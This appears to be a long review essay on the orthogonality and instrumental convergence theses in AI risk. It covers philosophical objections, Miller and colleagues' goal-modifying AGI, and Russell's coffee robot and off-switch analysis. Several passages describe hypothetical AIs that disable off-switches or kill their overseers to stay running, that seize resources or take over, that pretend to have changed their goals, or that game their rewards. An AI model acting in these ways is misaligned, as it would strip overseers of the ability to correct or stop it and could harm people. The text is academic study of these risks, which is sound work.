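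Current methods of building AI raise another difficulty for the strong form. Machines now learn most of their skills from data, and there is far more data about some aims than about others. Developers may therefore find it much easier to build a machine that is good at writing software than one that is good at pursuing a goal nobody has ever written about. A defender can answer that being good at a goal is different from trying to achieve it, and that the strong form already allows for goals that are hard in themselves. This answer works for an ideal agent that can learn whatever it needs, but less well for a trained system, which may learn its aims and its skills from the same examples.

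### Obliqueness and selection pressure

Some critics accept that strange minds are possible but object to treating intelligence and goals as separate parts. The philosopher Nick Land takes the most extreme position. He thinks that growing intelligence pulls every mind towards one final goal, more intelligence, so minds would move along a diagonal on Bostrom's graph. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both Land's view and Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, and that much of a mind falls between the two.

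One argument for obliqueness is that real agents have limited computing power. Nobody can calculate expected utility exactly in a complicated world, so a simple agent will have messy and partly inconsistent preferences. A very intelligent agent will be under pressure to tidy them up, for the reasons Omohundro gave. So preferences tend to change with intelligence. This seems correct, but it concerns the form of the preferences more than their content, since an agent with perfectly tidy preferences could still want to make paperclips.

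A second argument is that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from values. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sunshine equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to it in rain and 4 in sunshine, and going without is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The umbrella has an expected value of ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 and going without has ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent takes the umbrella. A second agent thinks rain twice as likely as sunshine (⅔ and ⅓) but cares half as much about what happens in rain. For this agent, the umbrella has an expected value of ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 4 = 4 and going without has ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 10, or about 3.3. Both expected values are a third lower than the first agent's, so the second agent also takes the umbrella.

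The trick works in general, because multiplying the weight of any state of the world by a positive number and dividing the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number never changes the agent's choices. If beliefs are not independent of intelligence, and one can always trade beliefs against values in this way, then it looks odd to claim that values are independent of intelligence. But the example shows only that an outsider can't tell the two agents apart by watching them choose, while an engineer who wrote the utility function as a separate file could. The argument has more force for brains and neural networks, because nobody has written such a file for them.

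The best argument for obliqueness is that an agent represents its goal using its concepts, and those concepts change as it becomes more intelligent. Someone who wants to please the spirits of the forest, for example, may no longer know what that goal means after learning biology. There may be several ways to translate the goal into the new concepts, and nothing in the original goal determines which is right. Intelligence therefore affects what the agent ends up pursuing, which is a real difficulty for the strong form. This is hardly reassuring, though, because human values would be subject to the same ambiguity.

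*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 30 April 2026, cites Taylor for support and goes further in Land's direction. The essay grants that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that weird minds are possible, but disputes that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay bound to some thin goal it happened to pick up in training. It calls the claim about possible minds *logical* orthogonality, and the claim that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training and competition *empirical* orthogonality.

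According to this argument, a machine devoted to paperclips must preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and keep pursuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training. It must also reject improvements to itself that would threaten the goal. Machines that pursue intelligence and power directly have none of these burdens, so over time the paperclip-maker loses to them. An older post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, makes a similar case by comparing an AI's goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilful designer can start an AI off with any goal, but some small disturbance will eventually topple it, leaving the goal of continuing to exist.

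Yudkowsky replies to arguments of this kind that a paperclip-maker can also seek intelligence and power as means, for as long as doing so is useful. The 2026 essay anticipates this reply and answers that it shows only that such a machine could do well in the race for a while, which leaves open whether its motives would survive long reflection and changes of concept. The distinction is fair, and it bears directly on the strong form because Yudkowsky agreed that any special difficulty in *keeping* a goal would count against him.

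How much a small handicap matters depends on how long the competition lasts. If two groups of machines start out equal, and devotion to paperclips makes one shrink by 5% relative to the other in every round, the difference is trivial after one round. After a hundred rounds, the group is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its rival's size. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since a paperclip-maker could pass Yudkowsky's test of 95% efficiency and still become tiny relative to its rivals if the competition went on long enough.

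The competition might also end early if one machine suppressed all its rivals, as in Bostrom's singleton scenario. Nothing would then select against its goal. The essay treats this possibility as the crux and argues that the winner would always need intelligence, because it would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it cannot fully model. That is true, but the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a paperclip-maker would need intelligence as a means. The need doesn't show that the machine would stop pursuing paperclips.

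The essay offers little evidence beyond an analogy with people. Evolution gave us a taste for status and exploration, and we ended up with category theory and rockets. This suggests that goals can extend to new pursuits as minds become more capable. But we also kept our appetite for sugar and sex, as the author admits, and nobody has observed a population of self-improving machines under selection. The author lists results that would change their mind, which few writers on either side have done. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

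### The forms side by side

| Who states it | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2012) | More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Armstrong, on which agents can exist | Highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence. | A large class of such goals that no efficient real-world agent could have |
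| Armstrong, on agents people could build | High intelligence rules out very few goals. | Incompleteness: large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have |
| Yudkowsky, weak form | For any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. | A tractable goal that no possible agent could pursue for its own sake |
| Yudkowsky, strong form | Wanting a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. | Agents that can keep certain tractable goals only through a defect or at a serious cost in efficiency |
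| The "practical version" that Aaronson rejects | Greater knowledge and intelligence do not tend to bring better goals. | A reliable tendency for better-informed minds to have better goals |
| Taylor, against the strong form | Goals neither stay independent of intelligence nor all converge on one point. | Realistic agents whose values stay fixed and separate while their beliefs improve, or whose goals all converge |
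| *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* | Competition and self-improvement favour minds that value intelligence itself. | Self-improving systems that keep arbitrary goals and still win in complex environments |

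## Objections to orthogonality in academic journals

*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018), published in the journal *Foresight*, questioned whether a very intelligent agent would have a final goal at all, and whether that goal would still make sense to it once it understood the world well. Such an agent can have a strange final goal only if both conditions hold. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, does not oppose the two theses. He groups them under "Omohundro–Bostrom theory", a name he coined in a 2016 book, and considers it the only framework anyone has for predicting what a superintelligent machine would want. He looked for its weak points in self-referring goals, a challenge from physics, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. He concluded that the criticisms are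 "far from conclusive" but justify some caution about predictions that rest on the theory.

### Goals that contradict themselves or stop making sense

Häggström added further examples to Bostrom's superintelligence that wants to be stupid. Such goals do lead to contradictions. An agent that wanted above all to have no final goals, for instance, would fail for as long as it was trying. But only goals that are about the agent's own mind produce this kind of contradiction, and making paperclips is not such a goal. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows these exceptions, as does Armstrong's narrower thesis.

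A more serious challenge comes from the physicist Max Tegmark (2014), who argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's reasons to understand the world better can conflict with its reasons to keep its goal. Suppose engineers build a machine to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing and gives no guidance on what to do instead. Tegmark thought the same could happen to "maximise the meaningfulness of human life", or to any other goal expressed in present human concepts.

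Taylor's later example of the spirits of the forest makes much the same point, and none of Bostrom's caveats covers it. Still, Tegmark grants that some goals would remain meaningful whatever a machine discovered. These are goals defined only by physical quantities, such as the entropy of the universe, its computing capacity, or the share of its matter that makes up one organism. He knew of none that was both definable and desirable. Human beings are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with such a goal could probably achieve it more fully by eliminating us. If Tegmark is right, the goals most likely to become meaningless are the ones that people would want a machine to have.

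Tegmark also expected a machine that understood itself to subvert its goal, much as people subvert the "goal" of their genes by using contraceptives. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because on his own account evolution never made people want as many descendants as possible. It gave them a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, which used to have that effect, and people still follow those desires. A machine that resembled us in this respect would keep whatever goals it had actually acquired and ignore the one its designers intended. That would give the designers reason to worry, but it wouldn't undermine orthogonality.

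Human motivation raises a different doubt. People were the most intelligent agents anyone had observed when Bostrom wrote, and it is hard to say what their final goals are. Häggström's later reply to two critics, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), describes people as trying out life goals more or less haphazardly until one suits them, and leaves open whether they have final goals at all. He and Danaher also discussed problems with the distinction between final and instrumental goals in a podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019). This doubt barely affects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about possible agents and does not need people among its examples. It matters more for predicting what intelligent machines will do, because if their goals turn out as muddled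 as ours, there may be no final goal to base a prediction on.

### Must a superintelligence be moral?

Häggström points out that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, would not by itself make an intelligent machine behave well. A sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to move the agent to act. Philosophers call this last claim moral internalism. In 2021 Häggström named this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it.

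In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung notes that the premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

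Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it still offers no protection. Internalists rarely deny that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics, give good moral advice, and feel no inclination to follow any of it. They deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, because they define a genuine judgement as one that motivates. Internalism therefore allows a machine to announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

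A machine without genuine moral judgements need not be any worse at planning, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires. It could therefore be superintelligent by that definition even if, as a critic could object, it lacks some knowledge. Bostrom had mostly just asserted that a very intelligent agent might never acquire the moral beliefs that motivate, and Dung thus supplies an argument for this claim.

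### A machine with reasons to change its goal

A machine might also change its final goal on purpose because other agents can see what the goal is. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) present this as a counterexample in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.) They distinguish two readings of Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary". The strong reading is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, and the weak reading is that more or less every such pair is compatible in at least one environment. Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms instead concern possible designs and how much difficulty a goal adds.

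The counterexample runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine wants only paperclips, and is not powerful enough to ignore what others do to it.
2. It could get more paperclips if others trusted its promises, but they can see that it will later have reason to break them.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.
4. By the standard of its present goal, it therefore does better if it visibly rewrites its utility function to make breaking a promise costly.
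5. A more intelligent machine understands such situations better, so how it rewrites its goal depends on its intelligence.
6. In this environment, goals and intelligence do not vary independently.

Step 4 can gain the machine paperclips, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Alice's help would give the machine three paperclips, and the reward it promises her would use up one. Once she has helped, the machine ends up with three paperclips if it breaks its promise and two if it keeps it. Alice foresees that it will break the promise, so she refuses to help, and the machine gets nothing. Now suppose the machine first changes its utility function so that a broken promise counts as a loss of two paperclips. Breaking the promise is then worth one paperclip and keeping it is worth two, so Alice helps, and the machine ends up with two paperclips instead of none.

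The paper opens with a story in which such changes accumulate. An AI that makes paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later adds the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

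Nobody could easily predict which changes a machine would make. Even honesty can leave it worse off. Suppose a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will destroy a weak castle, leave a strong one alone, and raid the fields if unsure. A machine that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the machine loses the castle half the time. A machine that everyone knows can lie leaves the attacker unsure, so its fields are raided every time. It is better off as a known liar if a raid does less than half as much damage as losing the castle.

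A series of goal changes can also defeat the original goal, even if each change looked worthwhile when it was made. Suppose the paperclip-maker allies itself with a thumbtack-maker, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to the two products. A stronger machine that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible then threatens war unless they share its values. By their new standard, enough extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip-maker now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that would be a loss by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

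Miller and colleagues' boldest claim is that in what they call hyper-competitive environments, the surviving machines may all end up with nearly the same utility function. In these environments, many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources, any small disadvantage is fatal, and nobody coordinates to limit the competition. Let *p* be the share of a machine's utility function that it devotes to influencing other machines. If a higher *p* brings more resources, competition pushes *p* towards 1. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but they are demanding. Machines that can make themselves trustworthy might well agree to cap *p*. Miller and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that each machine would be tempted to cheat where only one neighbour could see.

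The counterexample doesn't refute the weak reading, which requires only one environment where orthogonality holds. A machine that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment doesn't need anyone's trust, and Miller and colleagues say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. They acknowledged this limit in the title when the journal *Philosophies* published the paper later in 2020 as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

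Bostrom's statement is closer to the weak reading, because it says "in principle", although "freely vary" suggests the stronger one. He had also listed circumstances in which an agent would benefit from changing its final goals. Others had raised the idea too. Omohundro suggested in 2008 that a machine might add a taste for revenge to its utility function to deter attackers, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentioned an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. Miller and colleagues admit that one could equally treat their cases as exceptions to goal-content integrity. That seems the better description, because the machine in their story was both as intelligent as a person and devoted only to paperclips, even though the combination didn't last.

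According to the published abstract, nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about risk. This is slightly overstated, since people survive in the story because the machine had to bargain with them while it was weak. But a machine that became dominant quickly would not need to bargain. And as the paper points out, a machine does best if it can convince others that it has changed its goal without changing it.

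### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (*Ratio*, 2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis is true in one sense but deny that it can support the usual conclusion that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They reconstruct the argument for that conclusion from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

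Müller and Cannon argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. In their reading, the premise about control uses the word to mean general intelligence, like human intelligence but greater. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, they say, the word means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term between premises is invalid.

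If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, orthogonality looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand, for example, could come to see that this was a poor way to live. A machine that surpassed people in every domain should also be better at this kind of reflection.

The argument could instead use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence throughout. Machines already play Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a machine would have to consider the wider situation and notice, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon think this ability belongs to general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may use it to decide that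 the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A machine that could look far enough beyond the game to think of robbing a bank could presumably also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a system called AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

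However, their lists mix several kinds of thought. One supposedly inaccessible thought is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which Omohundro expected almost any self-improving machine to discover because inconsistency wastes resources. Another, that world domination may cause suffering, is largely a prediction that a good planner would make. But to act on the thought that some things matter more than winning, the machine would need a standard other than winning, and a search for ways to win does not supply one. The line between accessible and inaccessible thoughts therefore need not be arbitrary, because a machine could still judge everything it found by the same goal, however widely it searched for means.

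The reconstruction also leaves out instrumental convergence, which Bostrom needed to explain why a machine with a strange goal would take what people need. This omission doesn't answer the charge of ambiguity, but it means the two premises would not establish the conclusion even if "intelligence" had a single meaning.

### The replies to Müller and Cannon

Cannon posted a summary on LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would catch mistakes. Häggström, who had commented on an earlier draft of the paper, finished a reply within two months of its publication. He argues that all intelligence is instrumental, because he cannot think of any part of it that does not serve some goal.

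Müller and Cannon asked whether defenders of orthogonality believe that superintelligent agents could not reflect on their goals, could but would not, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act accordingly. Häggström rejects the first option because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely revise them. A paperclip-maker that considers switching to preserving ecosystems needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. Its only criterion is the number of paperclips, and switching usually produces fewer.

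In Häggström's example, a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker takes up ecosystem preservation. In return, the stronger machine offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip-maker agrees at once. It has changed its goal through reflection, but it considered only paperclips in doing so.

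Häggström also separates two senses in which a thought might be "accessible". A superintelligent machine can certainly consider the thought that killing everyone would be bad, but whether it accepts that thought depends partly on whether the thought is true, since an intelligent agent avoids false conclusions. He then says that for a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false if the number of wins stays the same. This overlooks that a superintelligent machine would surely know what people mean by the words. He does better when he says the machine could agree that killing people increases suffering, or breaks the Ten Commandments, and reply that it cares about Go.

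Häggström concedes that one of his arguments is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip-maker could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind in this way would never have had paperclips as its final goal. His answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the critics dispute. The assumption fails if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true.

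Even then people might not be safe. If objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that obeyed it might convert all available matter, including us, into whatever experiences pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom discusses this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people while the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. Häggström concludes that the Tall Order can lower the estimated risk but not to zero, so somebody who gave it a probability of 30% could reduce their estimate of the risk by at most 30%. He also reports Armstrong's suggestion that goals might drift towards a moderate number of end points, more than the single one that moral realism implies but far fewer than orthogonality allows. Designers would then have to start a machine near a good one.

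Dung's simpler reply is that a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in the world and still not care about morality. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about a machine that gets top marks in ethics. People seem to revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that their real final goals may be basic drives, such as hunger and the need for air, which they do not revise. This is doubtful, because some people starve themselves for a cause.

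Dung has a better argument from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, even a pointless one. In one boat-racing game, a system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. Dung takes the reward function to fix the system's final goal, but a survey in *Philosophy Compass* by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describes a case that counts against this. Researchers rewarded a system for collecting virtual apples and avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields. It kept collecting them even where there were no monsters and doing so only wasted effort. A system's goals can therefore differ from what its trainers rewarded, which further weakens the link between skill and good aims. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce a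 system with very broad abilities. If they could not, there would be some limit on the goals that a system with those abilities could have.

Bales and colleagues state the orthogonality thesis as the claim that arbitrarily high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, leaving out Bostrom's "in principle", which showed how little he was claiming. They argue that a system is dangerous if it is highly capable at the tasks that help in gaining power, even if it lacks general intelligence or anything like human understanding. This largely avoids Müller and Cannon's dilemma, because a machine could be good at hacking, strategy and persuasion without being good at living well. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever undergoing the kind of self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect. These examples show that human intelligence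 does not guarantee reflection, though they may not rule out that much greater intelligence would.

The dispute over the word "intelligence" has continued. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats an older complaint that maximising paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence, let alone superintelligence, though it accepts that badly specified goals are a real problem in AI. Bales and colleagues, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, note instead that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will all constrain these goals. They write that anyone who still thinks the goals will be close to arbitrary should explain why more clearly than defenders of the argument have done.

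## Stuart Russell's version in textbooks and in the 2019 exchange with Yann LeCun

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told engineers that they already assumed a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, while philosophers were still arguing about whether this was true. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook used in most introductory AI courses. In his 2019 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell quoted the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's 2014 book and called it "just a given" for anyone working within what he calls the standard model of AI.

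In the standard model, people specify a fixed objective and build a machine to achieve it. Reinforcement learning fits this model because the algorithm accepts any reward signal. A self-driving car likewise accepts any address, and Russell remarks that a car that gets better at driving won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The article comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. By that definition, a machine that is extremely good at a pointless task is intelligent, so the orthogonality thesis adds very little.

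This argument supports the modest thesis well but is weak support for anything stronger. Driving to any address takes the same skill, so the car example isn't evidence about goals that require different skills. Engineers can also give an algorithm any reward signal without getting a machine that pursues what the signal measures, as happened with the system that learned to collect shields.

Russell is also more confident than Bostrom about the philosophy. He writes that Hume "refuted" the idea that intelligence leads to the right goals, and presents the orthogonality thesis as Hume's position under a new name. Bostrom took care not to rely on Hume, but a reader who learns the thesis from Russell may think it depends on whether Hume was right.

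On this point, the article mainly argues against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of goals that people gave it, yet not understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that such behaviour is inevitable if the best plan for achieving the goal causes those problems. But he adds that the machine may well be aware of the problems and have no objective that takes them into account. This concedes Brooks's literal claim, which was about understanding, but doesn't weaken Russell's argument, which only requires the machine to be indifferent to the problems.

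### The coffee robot

Russell (2017) was already telling a workshop that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Human Compatible* spells the argument out:

1. A machine has the objective of fetching the coffee.
2. If it is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way.
3. Fetching the coffee therefore creates, as a "necessary subgoal", the objective of disabling the off-switch.
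4. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer, calculating pi and more or less any other definite objective.
5. If the objective conflicts with what people want, the machine will act against them before they can interfere, as the computer HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Russell thinks nobody needs to build in a survival instinct, so Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which orders robots to protect their own existence, is superfluous. He extends the argument to money, which is useful for many purposes in our present economy, and to computing power, algorithms and knowledge. He writes that machines will go on acquiring these "without limit", and that this "seems to create inevitable conflict with humans".

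Bostrom had said that many intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue the convergent values, and had listed exceptions to each of the five. Russell wrote in his book that any entity with a definite objective "will automatically act as if it also has instrumental goals". The *Spectrum* article goes further still, treating self-preservation, resource acquisition and, "in the extreme case", taking over the world as subgoals of any objective that we build in. Nothing in the coffee argument supports a claim that strong, because a robot that only has to cross a room and come back would gain little from taking over the world.

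Russell later gave the argument a mathematical form in his exchange with Yann LeCun. He described a toy Markov decision process, a model consisting of situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what follows, and rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the best solution necessarily includes pressing the button.

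Simple arithmetic shows why, and what the result depends on. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the human intervenes in time. If the agent leaves the human alone, it can expect 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing gains *p*, so the agent presses if *p* is above zero. Now suppose pressing carries a penalty of *c*, so that the agent gets 1 − *c*. It then presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. If the human intervenes one time in a thousand, a penalty of two thousandths is enough to make the agent leave the human alone.

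Pressing the button could delay the coffee, which matters if the agent values coffee less the later it arrives. The button could also fail and lead people to retaliate, or the designers could have written a penalty for harming people into the objective. Russell's result is correct for the model he described, but the words "however small" hold only because pressing the button has no downside in that model. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips would likewise go on checking for ever only if checking had no downside.

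The argument also assumes that the objective is fixed, so nobody can amend it once the robot has set off; that the robot is certain of the objective, so it never considers whether people would mind; and that the objective includes nothing except coffee. Russell would accept all of this, because he is attacking the standard model. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls that model unworkable as a basis for further progress, since people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. Russell uses convergence to argue that engineers should stop building one kind of machine, whereas Bostrom used it to predict what a superintelligence would do.

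Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that when people try to add the missing values to a machine's objective, they always leave something out, and the machine will often push whatever they left out to an extreme. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, for example, drives at 180 miles an hour. If people add the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic to stay at the limit, and it may push other cars aside at the terminal. If they add enough further considerations, it eventually drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry.

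Russell accepts that patching works for cars, because their effects are local and engineers can find most of the failures in simulators or on test drives. He doubts that it would work for a superintelligent system with effects all over the world, because nobody could simulate those effects or try again afterwards. He imagines such a system looking for a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, which then happened to his food, drink and family.

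The machine told to cure cancer does harm because its objective leaves something out, not because it seeks power or its own survival. This problem is separate from instrumental convergence, but convergence makes it worse by giving the machine a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

### What the textbooks teach

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995) ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, the book conveyed the idea of convergence through two examples, Omohundro's chess program and a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011), a post on LessWrong, quoted the passage and welcomed the subject's inclusion in a mainstream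 book. Russell and Norvig concluded only that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

The fourth edition came out in 2020. Another LessWrong post, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, noted that the subject had moved into the introduction, under the heading "Beneficial machines". Russell and Norvig now presented the ideas as their own views, whereas earlier they had reported what Omohundro and others thought. Orthogonality is implicit in the standard model, which lets engineers give a machine any objective. Instrumental convergence appears as the problem of a machine that won't let people switch it off, and chapter 16 proposes a solution.

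In that chapter, a robot called Robbie must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy, or to ask her first. Let *u* be the value of the booking to Harriet, which Robbie doesn't know, and let P(*u*) be the probability density that Robbie assigns to each possible value. If Robbie simply books the room, the expected value is

∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, taken over all values of *u*.

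If Robbie defers to Harriet, she lets the booking go ahead when *u* is positive and switches Robbie off when *u* is negative, which is worth 0. The expected value is then

∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u*, taken over the positive values only.

The second integral can't be smaller than the first, because it leaves out the negative part. The two are equal only if Robbie is certain that Harriet wouldn't mind the booking. For example, suppose Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40. Booking has an expected value of 10 and deferring has an expected value of 30, so Robbie has a reason to leave the switch alone. If Robbie is certain that the booking is worth 60, both options are worth 60 and Robbie no longer has that reason.

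The textbook's introduction overstates this result by saying that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. A machine that was certain of its objective could also have that incentive if it were rewarded for being switched off. The "only if" holds for the particular incentive in the hotel story.

That incentive also shrinks as Robbie becomes more certain. If Robbie is 99% sure that the booking is worth 60 and gives a 1% chance to −40, deferring gains only 0.4. If an interruption would harm Harriet by more than that, Robbie will go ahead without asking. The example also assumes that Harriet always knows what is good for her.

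Still, Robbie matters for the convergence thesis because it is a planner with a final goal, satisfying Harriet's preferences, and has a reason to keep the off-switch working. That is compatible with Bostrom's "many intelligent agents" but not with the *Spectrum* article's "any objective", unless "objective" means a target that the machine knows for certain.

Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* lists four hazards under rogue AI in its chapter on catastrophic risks: proxy gaming (doing well on a flawed measure of the intended goal), goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Power-seeking is the closest to instrumental convergence. Goal drift fits less easily with Bostrom's account, in which an agent has reason to preserve its goals (goal-content integrity), because an agent whose goals drift has failed to do so.

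### How three research papers worded the theses

Researchers who needed a paragraph of background usually took the theses directly from Bostrom and often left out the qualifications. The changes to the theses are small, but they don't all go in the same direction.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed that a machine that learns human values should start from the emotional systems all mammals share, such as care, fear and play. They introduce orthogonality as an "observation" that cognitive capacities are independent of goals, then quote a version which says that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, without the qualifier "more or less". That wording is Bostrom's own, from the opening of his 2014 chapter, where he qualifies the claim with the phrase "with some caveats" instead.

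Sarma and Hay then weaken the thesis again. They call their version "not a free orthogonality", because a goal limits which abilities an agent needs. For example, a system that picks out a family's most memorable photographs will use computer vision but not computer algebra. This restriction is sensible, and it goes further than the constraints Bostrom listed in 2012. But it concerns specialised software, and a machine with very broad abilities would be capable of both.

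The *AGI Safety Literature Review* says that "essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal" and infers that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. The inference is sound if "automatically" means that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such goals, but it doesn't justify predicting that smarter systems will usually have bad ones. The review, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Like Russell's definition, this makes much of the orthogonality thesis true by definition.

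At first they say only that instrumental goals will "often coincide", but a few pages later they describe self-improvement as a goal of "almost any" artificial general intelligence. They also report a doubt that neither thesis addresses. Eric Drexler suggested to them in 2017 that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any part of it being an agent that plans towards a goal. The convergence thesis would not apply in that case, because it describes agents. They also report Bostrom's worry that the rewards for giving such tools more general abilities would be too great to resist.

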